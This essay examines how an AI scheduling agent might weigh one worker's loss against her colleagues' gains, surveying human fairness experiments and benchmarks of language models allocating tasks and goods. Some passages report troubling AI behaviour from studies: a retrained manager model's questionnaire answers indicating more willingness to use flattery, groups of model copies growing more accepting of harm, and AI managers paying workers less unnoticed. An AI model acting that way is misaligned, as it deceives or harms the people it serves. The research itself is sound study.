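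However, the experiments are a poor guide to the large-cost meeting. No guest lost anything, and there were only two guests, so no majority could outvote anyone. The choices were also close, such as 4 and 8 against 5 and 5. Gates and colleagues don't know whether their results would hold in larger groups, and they expect losses to change what people do.

In a 1984 experiment by Yaari and Bar-Hillel, participants divided fruit between two people. When the recipients needed the fruit's vitamins for their health, 82% of participants chose the maximin division. When the recipients just liked the taste, 28% chose it, and 35% chose the division with the largest sum. People may therefore protect Ana's sleep but not her dinner, because they see her sleep as a need and her dinner as a preference. An agent given only the number of points she would lose couldn't make that distinction.

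### The sum against the Nash product

Gates and colleagues didn't include the Nash product among their rules, but *Intuitions of Compromise* (Moore, Choi and Levine, 2024) compared it directly with the sum. The participants, all US adults, imagined that the local health department wanted feedback on three proposals affecting three equally large groups. The proposals might make medical visits cheaper, shorten waiting or travel times, or lengthen people's lives. Participants chose the proposal they considered the "best compromise".

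In one example, a proposal saves each of three groups $51 a visit, while another saves two groups $101 each and the third group $1. The unequal proposal has the higher sum, 203 to 153, but the equal one has the higher Nash product, 132,651 to 10,201. Some participants saw a bar chart in which a proposal's total area matched its sum, and others saw three-dimensional boxes whose volume matched its Nash product, with 102 people in each condition. These are the shares of answers in cases where the two rules favoured different proposals.

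| | Bar chart | Boxes | Both | Numbers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash product's choice | 76% | 67% | 73% | 54% |
| Sum's choice | 12% | 18% | 11% | 17% |
| Remaining proposal | 12% | 15% | 16% | 29% |

People favoured the Nash product most clearly when they saw the bar chart, even though that chart was designed to make the sum visible. The results without a chart are less reliable, because many people had probably lost track of the numbers. When both rules selected the same proposal, only 42% of answers without a chart picked it, compared with 64% to 76% in the other conditions.

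These cases are better evidence that people reject adding the gains than that they favour multiplying them. The groups could gain only 1, 51 or 101. With those amounts, the two rules can disagree outright only when one proposal gives every group 51 and another gives one group 1 and the other two 101. Maximin would also choose the equal proposal, as would anyone who likes equality. The wording may also have led people to choose it, because a proposal that gives one group almost nothing hardly sounds like a compromise.

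Moore and colleagues found the same pattern with random amounts between 1 and 101. People in their study also preferred the Nash product's choice to maximin's. They preferred it to the choice from a sum with a penalty for inequality at nearly every size of penalty, though at two sizes these two rules never disagreed. The researchers leave open how people arrive at these answers, and don't claim that people multiply in their heads.

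Other experiments suggest that maximin is too strict for many people. Moore and colleagues cite one by Bruner in which participants preferred the highest total to the best result for the worst off. In a 1987 study that Gates and colleagues mention, people preferred to maximise average income while guaranteeing everyone a minimum. This preference resembles Sakamoto's rule, which gives extra weight to anyone below a threshold.

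Every group gained something in Moore's scenarios, but Ana loses, so the results may not carry over to her case. The choice of rule may also matter less often than the experiment suggests. Moore and colleagues found that the sum and the Nash product disagree in roughly 1.5%, 1% and 0.7% of cases in three existing datasets of moral judgements and dilemmas. They point out that even a small share can amount to many automated decisions.

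Moore and colleagues gave the same scenarios to language models, with written descriptions of the calculations in place of the charts. The best model, a 2023 version of GPT-4, chose the proposal favoured by the Nash product even more often than people did. When both rules favoured the same proposal and the amounts were random, GPT-4 picked that proposal more often than chance in every condition. With amounts of 1, 51 and 101, it did so only when given the steps for the Nash product alone, whereas people did so in all four conditions. Moore and colleagues infer that something other than these two calculations also affected GPT-4's choices. Smaller models' choices were closer to chance.

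### Lower pay without complaints

All of these participants judged a situation from outside. In *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) studied people who were being managed themselves. In a workplace built inside the video game Minecraft, 382 workers each had three ten-minute attempts to make an iron pickaxe. After each attempt, a manager rated the worker as a beginner, intermediate or advanced, which earned the worker a bonus of 0, 20 or 50 cents respectively.

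Workers were assigned at random to one of four kinds of manager.

| Manager | Rated "advanced" | Average bonus per round |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 46% | 29 cents |
| Human with advice from the AI | 31% | 26 cents |
| AI using rules written by people | 1% | 18 cents |
| AI trained on ratings of gameplay videos | 1% | 11 cents |

The rule-based AI paid about 40% less than human managers did. Yet its workers rated their treatment as equally fair, on average, and their motivation did not clearly drop. Workers felt much less fairly treated when a human manager rated them lower than they had rated themselves. This reaction was weaker when the rating came from the rule-based AI. Dong and colleagues suggest that people are less likely to see disrespect in a low rating from a machine.

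Workers don't accept everything an AI manager does. The second AI paid about 60% less than the human managers, and both fairness ratings and motivation fell. It was harsher and also judged workers differently, so the experiment can't show which difference caused the drop.

The 40% figure is a difference between groups of workers who couldn't compare their bonuses, so nobody saw their pay go down. It came to 33 cents over three rounds. Everyone also received $7.80 for the session, so total pay was only about 4% lower. The human managers were also generous with bonuses they didn't have to pay for themselves. They rated 46% of attempts as advanced, though only 31% of workers had described themselves that way. The rule-based AI was less likely than the managers to rate workers above their own estimates, but there was no clear evidence that it rated more workers below their estimates.

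Even so, the result suggests that satisfaction can be an unreliable check on whether a schedule is fair. Suppose Ana's agent asks the team every month whether it treats them fairly, and carries on as long as the scores stay high. In the Minecraft experiment, the group with human managers and the group with the rule-based AI would both have passed this check, although one earned much less for the same task. The workers' sense of fairness couldn't reveal that difference, whatever the right bonus was.

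People can accept a burden because they don't know others have been spared it. Ana may agree to a 3 a.m. call because she assumes everyone takes a turn. She may also be afraid of looking difficult. Her agreement would count for more if she could see the whole team's schedule, talk to her colleagues and refuse without being punished. The Minecraft workers couldn't talk to one another, and Dong and colleagues warn that AI management could lead to "silent exploitation".

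Something similar happened outside the laboratory when an app switched to an undisclosed pay formula. Calacci and Pentland (2022), in *Bargaining with the Black-Box*, examined data from 140 of its workers. Average pay per order rose, but almost half of the workers had their pay cut without announcement. An agent that tracked only the average would have recorded an improvement, and workers who hadn't noticed a cut could hardly complain about it.

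### The same work, but apparently fairer

The strongest evidence that perceived fairness can differ even when the actual distribution doesn't is from a warehouse of the Chinese retailer Alibaba. *The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity* (Bai, Dai and colleagues, 2022) reports a 15-day experiment that varied how workers received their "pick lists", the lists of goods to collect from the shelves. Half of the workers scanned a barcode and got their list from a machine, and a person handed the others theirs. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Startling Productivity Leap*, there were 50 workers and nearly 4,500 lists, and an algorithm set the work for both groups.

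Workers who got their lists from the machine rated the process about one standard deviation fairer, a large difference. They were also 16% to 18% more efficient. The same rule assigned everyone's work, so a fairer rule can't explain these differences. McGill Delve's *The trust-building power of task-assignment algorithms* attributes the effect to the workers' belief in the algorithm's fairness. Bai and colleagues found much the same in a second group of warehouse workers, and people in the United States who imagined doing the job also thought the algorithm was fairer.

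The workers were paid by the hour, so they collected more goods for the same pay. Perhaps they were happier because they no longer suspected the manager of favouritism, and that would be a benefit. But the experiment didn't measure how tired they were or how their working day went. An employer could get the same increase in output by attributing an unfair rule to a machine.

Other workers trust algorithms less. Abel, Dawi and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Aversion in Prosocial Tasks*, asked 1,491 volunteers to write fundraising messages for a food charity. Those who expected an AI to judge their messages thought the process was less fair than those who expected human judges. Among volunteers who cared less about the cause, expecting an AI judge reduced effort by 11% to 14%. Telling volunteers that the AI had been instructed to use human criteria, such as how sympathetic a message was,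 didn't help. *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) found that having an algorithm assign cases at a Peruvian environmental agency, instead of having managers do it, lowered the share completed on time by 5 percentage points.

The type of work may explain some of this. Collected goods are easy to count, and workers may mostly want the lists handed out impartially. The volunteers doubted that an AI could recognise a good message, and this doubt explained much more of their loss of effort than concerns about fairness did. An agent can easily count the night calls it shares out, but judging how much a night call harms Ana is more like judging a message.

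### What shift workers consider fair

Lee, Nigam and colleagues (2021), in *Participatory Algorithmic Management*, interviewed 25 shift workers in the United States and helped each of them build two models. One described the schedules the worker wanted, and the other described who should get a shift when several people could take it. Workers chose one option from each of about 28 pairs for schedules and 34 for fairness, and the program estimated how much each factor mattered to them. Lee and colleagues also interviewed three managers.

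The workers wanted very different schedules. Some preferred as many hours as possible, while others would give up hours to work the same days each week. Nearly every factor mattered most to at least one worker. They also disagreed about tasks. Of the 18 who had worked as cashiers, six liked that task best and five liked it least. The schedule models predicted only 56% of choices correctly, barely better than chance, so even an agent that asks dozens of questions may not know what a worker wants.

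Workers' views about fairness were more alike, and the models of those views were right 84% of the time. Most workers favoured colleagues who were reliable and good at the job, and then considered need, for example whether someone had received fewer hours than they asked for. Seniority counted least, though full-time workers gave it more weight (an average of 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1) than part-time workers did (0.10).

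This is a problem for any attempt to derive a welfare function from people's views. The sum, maximin and the Nash product don't depend on whether Ana is reliable, yet these workers put reliability first. They were distributing shifts as something people can earn, and they may not decide who has to get up at three in the morning the same way. Rewarding reliability can also make things worse for someone who already has a bad schedule. If night calls make Ana late for her morning shifts, she will look less reliable and lose the next good slot too.

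Workers also changed their minds during the exercise, so a quick poll would have recorded views they later revised. After comparing realistic cases, they gave less weight to reliability and performance and more to some needs. One said she used to think performance was "really important" but had come to see the number of hours as slightly more important. When Lee and colleagues showed them the weights they had first stated and the weights the program had learned, 21 of the 25 preferred the learned fairness model.

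### Should the group choose the rule?

A survey can establish which rule people will accept, but a majority can accept an unjust rule. Surveys still have some bearing on which rule is right, because philosophers often argue from their own intuitions about cases, and Moore and colleagues' experiment tests whether ordinary people share them. Broome's doubt about intuitions involving billions of people doesn't apply to a case with two guests and four drinks. A utilitarian can still say that people misjudge small cases out of habit, but must then explain the habit without assuming that maximizing total wellbeing is correct.

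The best argument for letting a team choose the rule is that someone has to choose it. *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (2026) distinguishes between applying a rule correctly, choosing one when nobody has specified it, and having the authority to choose it. If Ana, Ben and Dana ask an agent where to have lunch and it names the steakhouse, it has favoured the average rating over the lowest, whether or not anyone wanted it to. Letting the three of them choose the rule at least makes that choice explicit. Taking part gave the shift workers a sense of power over their work, and a team that has agreed to a rule probably has less reason to cheat.

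*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that knowing accurately how people's views differ doesn't determine what a system should do about it. When the stakes are high, the rule it follows may need to be justified through participation or by an institution.

The team also needs a way to combine its members' preferred rules. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) describes a method for combining views about transplant policy. The method works out how much weight each person gives to each consideration, scales everyone's weights to the same overall length and averages them. Following the average is then equivalent to maximising the sum of everyone's scores. Other methods are possible, but a designer who asks people what they want and averages their answers is using a utilitarian rule to choose the one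 the agent will follow.

Averaging can also make the same people lose again and again. Suppose each member of Ana's team gives late slots a weight between −1 and 1. Her nine colleagues choose 1 and Ana chooses −1, so the average is 0.8 and the agent picks the late slot every week. If influence were proportional, Ana would get her way about one week in ten. *The End Justifies the Mean* (2026) raises this worry about any rule a group uses repeatedly, and cites earlier work in which averaging produced rankings that almost never matched the minority's.

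Whoever runs the vote can also influence the result through how the options are presented. Support for the Nash product was 76% with a bar chart and 54% with numbers alone, and describing fruit as a source of vitamins instead of a treat nearly tripled support for maximin. If the team votes when everyone already knows where Ana lives, her nine colleagues can see that they would gain from the sum and only she would gain from maximin, so the vote on the rule is in effect a vote on her meeting. Asking outsiders avoids this problem, but they know less about how the night calls affect her.

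## How do language models weigh one member against the group?

A language model that schedules a team's work has to weigh Ana's loss against her colleagues' gains, even if nobody has chosen a rule for doing so. To study how models do this, researchers have had them assign tasks, divide goods, judge their own shares and rate moral statements. Some researchers conclude that the models are utilitarian, but they often measured something other than wellbeing.

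### A mayor with twelve workers

*Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) uses the task closest to a supervising agent's job. A language model plays the mayor of a small town and assigns a long series of tasks to twelve members, which are smaller language models. The tasks are maths problems and questions that require facts from several sources. A member that gets a task earns a commission whether or not it finds the answer. If it fails, the mayor can give the task to another member, which also earns a commission.

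Shi and colleagues built 63 sequences of 50 tasks each. Within a sequence, the same members tend to do well on every task, so a mayor who always picks the strongest gets more done but leaves the others idle. After each assignment, the mayor sees every member's record and two overall figures:

- The *return* is the number of correct answers divided by the cost of computing all the answers.
- The *Gini coefficient* measures inequality in the number of tasks. It is 0 if everyone has had equally many, and it approaches 1 as one member gets them all.

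The final score is (1 − Gini) × return. If six of the twelve members share all the tasks equally and the other six get none, 1 − Gini is 0.5. If only three members share them, it is 0.25.

This table compares seven of the 20 models with three simple rules. The scores differ a little from the product of the other two columns, presumably because they are averages over many sequences.

| | Equality (1 − Gini) | Return | Score |
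|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.594 | 53.89 | 30.13 |
| Hunyuan-TurboS | 0.446 | 69.46 | 28.06 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.490 | 68.93 | 27.98 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.525 | 48.20 | 24.20 |
| Grok 4 | 0.619 | 34.93 | 22.20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.444 | 46.79 | 18.66 |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning) | 0.415 | 44.26 | 17.97 |
| Rule: pick at random | 0.817 | 33.80 | 27.63 |
| Rule: pick whoever has had the fewest tasks | 0.959 | 38.90 | 36.46 |
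| Rule: pick from those with the best return so far | 0.250 | 122.19 | 31.24 |

Of the 20 models tested, all 2025 versions, DeepSeek-V3 ranked first and GPT-5 last. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which shared first place in a popular ranking of chat models, finished 13th and 19th. The models' equality scores ranged from 0.415 to 0.637, about as unequal as dividing all the work among five to eight of the twelve members. Shi and colleagues conclude that most models have a "strong default utilitarian orientation".

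### Does favouring productive workers make a model utilitarian?

The benchmark uses "welfare" to mean the number of tasks a member has received, not the member's wellbeing. Each task brings one commission to whoever receives it, so the total doesn't depend on how the tasks are divided. If Ana and Ben share ten tasks, they get ten commissions in total whether they split the tasks five and five or nine and one. But suppose each further task adds less to a person's wellbeing than the one before, for example because wellbeing is the square root of the number of tasks. Total wellbeing is then 4.47 with the even split and 4 with the uneven one, so a utilitarian would divide the tasks equally.

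The rule about failed tasks makes the label even less apt. A mayor trying to maximise the members' total income would pick those who fail, because each failure leads to another commission. A utilitarian might favour concentrating work on strong members if the extra output did somebody enough good, but nobody in the simulation benefits from a correct answer.

The models weren't especially good at raising output either. Their highest return was 69, compared with 122 for the rule that picks from the members with the best return so far. Shi and colleagues multiplied the two measures into a single score to penalise doing well on only one of them. On that score, random assignment beat 15 of the 20 models. The rule that picks whoever has had the fewest tasks beat all 20, and so did the rule that considers only return, despite the penalty. Grok 4 achieved almost the same return as random assignment,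 with much more inequality.

Part of the explanation is that some models relied too heavily on first impressions. At the start, the mayor sees a profile of each member with its scores on standard ability tests. For Grok 4, the number of tasks a member received had a correlation of 0.88 with its profile but only 0.26 with its actual return. For DeepSeek-V3, the figures were 0.56 and 0.76. The profiles also leave out running costs, so an able but expensive member looks better than it is. An agent with this habit would keep giving the good assignments to the colleague with the best CV. Even a total utilitarian would object, because the others would lose out and the team would gain little or nothing.

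The mayor's instructions were also to allocate work "fairly and efficiently", with no explanation of how to trade one off against the other. The results therefore show how models act on a vague instruction that mentions both goals, not what a model would do if told only to make the team as well off as possible.

### Shorter answers and threats of dismissal

Shi and colleagues had nine of the models explain their choices briefly, or in a single sentence. They report that models became more utilitarian when they reasoned less, with lower equality and higher returns. Their detailed results support only the claim about equality. When models had to use one sentence, equality fell for eight of the nine, but the return also fell for four. Hunyuan-TurboS did worse on both measures, with equality falling from 0.446 to 0.262 and the return from 69 to 47. OpenAI's o3 also made less equal choices, although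 its answers were no shorter on average. Still, a company that limits the length of a model's answers to save money should check whether this changes who gets the work.

In another test, Shi and colleagues added a sentence or two to the prompt for ten models. In one version they warned the mayor to be fair or "risk dismissal", and in another they promised that fairness would strengthen the mayor's position. On average, the threat and the promise each raised equality by 0.08 and lowered the return by 6 or 7 points. Appeals to justice or to the team's shared values raised equality by only 0.02 or 0.03. The threat had the largest effect on Claude Sonnet 4, whose equality score rose by about 0.2 and whose return fell by about a quarter.

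Shi and colleagues infer that models respond more to concrete consequences than to moral arguments. But the threat and the promise came with a direct order, "You must be fair", and the moral appeals didn't, so the order alone might have had the same effect. Under all four prompts, every model still distributed tasks less equally than random assignment does.

### Dividing goods when people gain different amounts

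Researchers can tell whether a model follows the sum only if they know what each person gains under each option. In *Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models*, Cookson, Ebadian and Shah (2026) gave three 2024 models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) a list of how much each person valued each object and asked for a fair allocation. They compared the answers with those of an algorithm that maximises the Nash product.

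Their main measure of fairness is envy-freeness up to one good. An allocation meets this standard if nobody would prefer another person's bundle once its best item is removed. If it falls short, its score is the share of the standard that the most envious person gets. Suppose a company has four identical machines to divide between Ben, who values each at 6, and Ana, who values each at 5.

| Ben gets | Ana gets | Sum | Nash product | Envy score |
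|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 24 | 0 | 0% |
| 3 | 1 | 23 | 90 | 50% |
| 2 | 2 | 22 | 120 | 100% |

In the middle row, Ana values her one machine at 5 and Ben's bundle without one machine at 10, so the score is 50%. The sum is highest when Ben gets everything, while the Nash product is highest when each gets two machines. The total is only 8% lower in the last row than in the first.

On average, the three models reached 92% to 94% of the highest possible total. Their average envy scores, where higher means less envy, were 35% for GPT-4o, 36% for Claude and 17% for Gemini. The Nash algorithm reached 86% of the highest total and always scored 100% for envy. As Cookson and colleagues raised some people's values across the board, the algorithm's allocations stayed fair but fell further below the highest total, while the models kept the total high and became less fair. This is much better evidence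 of a utilitarian tendency than the mayor's results, because the total that stayed high was a sum of individual gains.

It may also be evidence of a shortcut. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning, and giving each object to whoever values it most maximises the sum and is far easier than comparing whole bundles. When Cookson and colleagues listed the values object by object, so that the competing numbers sat next to each other, Claude and Gemini reached higher totals. And when there were exactly as many objects as people, the models more often gave everyone the same number of objects, even where this lowered the total, which a committed utilitarian wouldn't do.

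The models also did better on fairness in 4,835 real disputes from Spliddit, a website that helps people divide things. Each person there has 1,000 points to spread over the objects, so nobody can value every object more than another person does. In the compromise experiment by Moore and colleagues, GPT-4 mostly chose the proposal with the highest Nash product, but it picked from three ready-made options. So models from the same company can look utilitarian or egalitarian depending on how a researcher sets up the choice.

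Describing the people as siblings dividing heirlooms, or as corporate teams dividing machines, made little difference. Explaining the envy standard and asking the models to meet it made their allocations fairer, but they still became less fair as people's values diverged. When the same standard was presented as a pure maths problem, with no mention of fairness or of dividing goods, GPT-4o and Gemini stayed about equally fair as values diverged, while Claude continued to favour the total. Cookson and colleagues conclude that a designer who wants a particular rule should state it as a formula and leave out the word "fair".

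They also suggest using a language model only to work out what people want and leaving the allocation to an ordinary algorithm. That seems safer for a scheduling agent, because the algorithm applies the same rule every time.

### An AI manager with measurable weights

Foster and Rawski, in *Aligning AI Decision-Making with Organizational Values*, estimated the weights behind a model's choices. They used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, as the manager of an imaginary firm. In each of 1,000 problems, it chose between two to five options for wages, prices or social investment. The prompt listed what each option was worth in dollars to shareholders, employees, customers and society. Foster and Rawski assume that the model maximises

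$$U = \Big(\sum_k \theta_k W_k^{\rho}\Big)^{1/\rho},$$

where $W_k$ is the welfare of group $k$ and $\theta_k$ is the group's weight. The weights add up to 1. The number $\rho$ does the same job as $\eta$ in the prioritarian formula, with $\rho = 1 - \eta$. At $\rho = 1$ the rule is a weighted sum, and as $\rho$ approaches 0 it becomes a weighted version of the Nash product.

One of their problems is a choice among four wages. Customers and society are equally well off under all four, so the choice depends only on the other two groups.

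| Wage | Shareholders | Employees |
|---|---|---|
| $7.07 | 20.29 | 4.46 |
| $8.03 | 15.64 | 9.12 |
| $8.19 | 14.86 | 9.89 |
| $11.32 | −0.31 | 25.07 |

Each row adds up to about 24.75, because a higher wage only moves money from one group to the other. An unweighted sum therefore gives no reason to prefer one wage over another, and the choice depends on the weights and on $\rho$. A manager who cares only about shareholders picks $7.07, while one who gives them no weight picks $11.32, although the firm then loses money. A manager who weighs the groups equally and clearly dislikes inequality picks $8.19, which comes closest to an even split.

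Without further instructions, the model put employees and shareholders ahead of customers and society. Foster and Rawski then told it that it worked for a profit-seeking firm, a non-profit, or a firm that tries to maximise everyone's welfare. Its choices moved only part of the way in the intended direction. Finally, they trained three versions of the model on 10,000 further problems. For each problem, the training data paired the option that a target formula ranked highest with a random alternative and marked the first as better. The trained versions followed their targets more reliably on the original problems.

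So a designer can apparently train a chosen welfare function into a model, at least a small one. But the estimate of $\rho$ depends partly on a constant that Foster and Rawski add to every figure because the formula can't handle negative welfare. Shifting everybody's level can change the ranking, as with the Nash product for Ana's team. "Employees" is also a single figure for the whole workforce, so it would hide a loss to one employee who had to work all the night shifts.

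Training also had side effects. Foster and Rawski gave each version a personality questionnaire before and after training. The non-profit version's average agreement with the statement that it wouldn't use flattery to get a raise fell from 4.82 to 1.98. A questionnaire is weak evidence of how a program will behave, but this result is a good reason to test a retrained manager on more than its allocations.

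### How strictly models judge their own share

Ana might have her own assistant negotiate with the scheduling agent, and that assistant's standards would then matter too. In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked models to judge shares as if they were the person receiving them, using the same questions that 150 people had answered in an earlier experiment. The respondent plays one of four pirates dividing ten objects and says whether their own share is acceptable. In one question, the whole treasure is worth $236 to the respondent and their share is worth $73, which is more than $59, a quarter of the total.

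Han and colleagues tested models of several sizes, including Phi-4, Gemma 3, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.6-Terra. When respondents could see everyone's bundles, people accepted 86% of the shares that met one of three common standards, such as being worth at least a quarter of the total, while GPT-5.6-Terra accepted 19%. When respondents could see only their own share, people accepted 80% and GPT-5.6-Terra accepted 33%. Most models were much more likely than people to accept a share when nobody else had a bundle the respondent would have preferred, and much less likely otherwise.

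In another version, respondents could swap bundles with another pirate. When a swap would have left both sides at least as well off, people took it less than half the time, while every model took it more than 80% of the time. Most of the models never made themselves worse off with a swap that helped the other pirate, but a substantial fraction of people did. Across all the questions, the models matched the individual person's answer only 55% to 67% of the time, and the most advanced models did no better than the small ones.

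The wording of the question also affected which standard a model used. Han and colleagues examined the written reasoning of three models. When asked whether a share was acceptable, the models usually compared it with an equal share or with what the others had. When asked whether they wanted to swap, they mostly considered only their own gain, unless the division was already free of envy. Ana's assistant might therefore apply one standard to "Is this slot acceptable?" and another to "Would you trade slots with Ben?"

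A strict assistant isn't necessarily good for the person it represents. When people divide things that can't be split, every allocation often leaves someone envious. If all ten members of Ana's team had assistants that insisted on a schedule that left no one envious, the assistants could reject every schedule, including some that all ten people would have accepted. Han and colleagues trained two models on the human answers. One mostly learned to repeat the most common answer, and the other became much less accurate on the swap questions.

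### Equal concern and willingness to harm

Psychologists measure two utilitarian attitudes separately. *Impartial beneficence* means caring equally about everyone. Someone with this attitude would tend to agree, for example, that it is wrong to keep money you don't need when it could do others a lot of good. *Instrumental harm* means being willing to harm some people for a greater benefit to others. A total utilitarian accepts both. In the large-cost version of the meeting, equal concern means counting a point of Ana's wellbeing the same as a point of the manager's. Moving the meeting also takes some willingness to make Ana worse off to benefit her colleagues.

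In *The Greatest Good Benchmark*, Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models from 2023 and 2024 to rate nine statements from a standard questionnaire on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). They repeated each statement ten times in each of six wordings, because models are sensitive to how a scale is presented. Here are the results for five of the models, with the average for a sample of the general public.

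| | Impartial beneficence | Instrumental harm |
|---|---|---|
| General public | 3.65 | 3.31 |
| GPT-4 | 3.64 | 2.04 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 3.13 | 2.97 |
| Llama 3 70B | 4.01 | 2.02 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 5.82 | 1.65 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.15 | 1.53 |

Of the 11 models with consistent answers about harm, nine scored significantly below the public on accepting it, and only one scored above. On equal concern, ten of the 14 consistent models scored above the public. The exceptions were mostly larger models, and Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored below the public. Marraffini and colleagues note that the usual combination, strong equal concern with strong rejection of harm, doesn't match any established moral theory.

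Averaging the two columns into a single "utilitarian score" would hide how differently Gemini 1.0 Pro and the public answered, since their averages are 3.7 and 3.5. Such results also go out of date quickly. Gemini's score for equal concern fell from 5.82 to 3.15 between one version and the next.

It is hard to say what these answers imply for Ana. A model that rejects sacrificing innocent people may still move a meeting, because no lives are at stake. A model may also agree with a statement without acting on it. For example, the models that concentrated work on a few members in the mayor's task might well have agreed that everyone matters equally.

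### When several copies discuss a case

Companies increasingly have several models work on a problem together, and a group may decide differently from its members. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025) tested this with GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3, Gemma 3 and three of Alibaba's Qwen models. Each model, working alone, first rated how acceptable it was to harm someone for the greater good in a given case. Then two or three copies of the same model discussed the case for six rounds, and each copy gave a final private rating.

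All six models approved of the harm more after discussion, although for GPT-4.1 the change was clear only in groups of three. The increase appeared in what psychologists call personal dilemmas, such as pushing one person to their death to save five, where the odds of a higher rating rose by about 80%. Ratings didn't change significantly in impersonal dilemmas, such as flipping a switch with the same result. Moving Ana's meeting is probably closer to flipping a switch, so the finding may not apply to ordinary scheduling. The increase would be more worrying in a hospital, and a safety test of a single copy would not detect it.

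Human groups also become more utilitarian in such discussions, apparently because they pay more attention to consequences. In language models, the reason seems to differ from model to model. Acceptance of instrumental harm rose in five of the six models on the questionnaire that Marraffini's team used. Keshmirian and colleagues also report that equal concern rose overall, but their breakdown by model shows a clear fall in three models and no clear rise in any, so this part of the explanation is doubtful.

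Dilemmas about killing may also be a poor guide to how groups divide resources. Keshmirian and colleagues cite an experiment in which people moved towards allocations that helped the worst off after discussing how to divide scarce resources. Whether groups of models would do the same is an open question, and it is more relevant to a team like Ana's than the dilemmas about killing are.

Models that act for different people may give each other's interests little weight. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which pairs of players searched for food where the richest spots were also the most dangerous. Each player chose a spot, then the pair went to the midpoint between the two spots and shared the result equally. Okada's team fitted a model to each player's choices to estimate how much weight they gave their partner's outcome. The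 average was 0.34 for 764 people and 0.21 for 800 agents based on Llama 3.3 70B. For 42% of the agents, the estimate was zero or less.

The agents still moved towards their partners' preferred spots, as people did. People also responded to each other's latest moves, but the agents showed no detectable sign of doing so. If Ana and Ben each sent such an agent to negotiate, a compromise on the first day wouldn't mean that either agent would return a favour later.

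### A test that could tell the rules apart

These studies count tasks, add up stated values or dollars, or record a model's answers about a dilemma, but none measures anyone's wellbeing. None tests limited aggregation directly either. That would require keeping one person's loss fixed while varying both the number of people who gain and the size of each gain. The most recent model in any of the studies is GPT-5.6-Terra, which judged only its own share.

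A researcher could easily build such a test from the version of the meeting where the loss is large. The researcher would tell the model how much each colleague would gain, then keep adding colleagues until the model decides to move the meeting. The table shows how many colleagues it takes under four rules, with a relevance threshold of one fifth for limited aggregation.

| | Each gains 4 | Each gains 1 | Each gains 0.01 |
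|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2 | 7 | 601 |
| Nash product | 3 | 10 | 917 |
| Limited aggregation | 2 | never | never |
| Maximin | never | never | never |

Each rule produces a different pattern of choices. A model that moves the meeting for two people who gain 4 each, but not for a million people who gain 1 each, is doing something like limited aggregation. A model that adds up every gain would move the meeting for the million people too. The researcher could find the limited-aggregation model's threshold by testing gains between 1 and 4.

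The researcher would have to ask each question in several wordings, because Han and colleagues found that wording can change the standard a model applies. The researcher could also vary Ana's job title, because earlier tests of models with several users suggested that at least one model relied partly on titles. Real teams don't state their losses in points, so a second round could replace "Ana falls to 4" with a message in which she says that three in the morning is a bit late for her.
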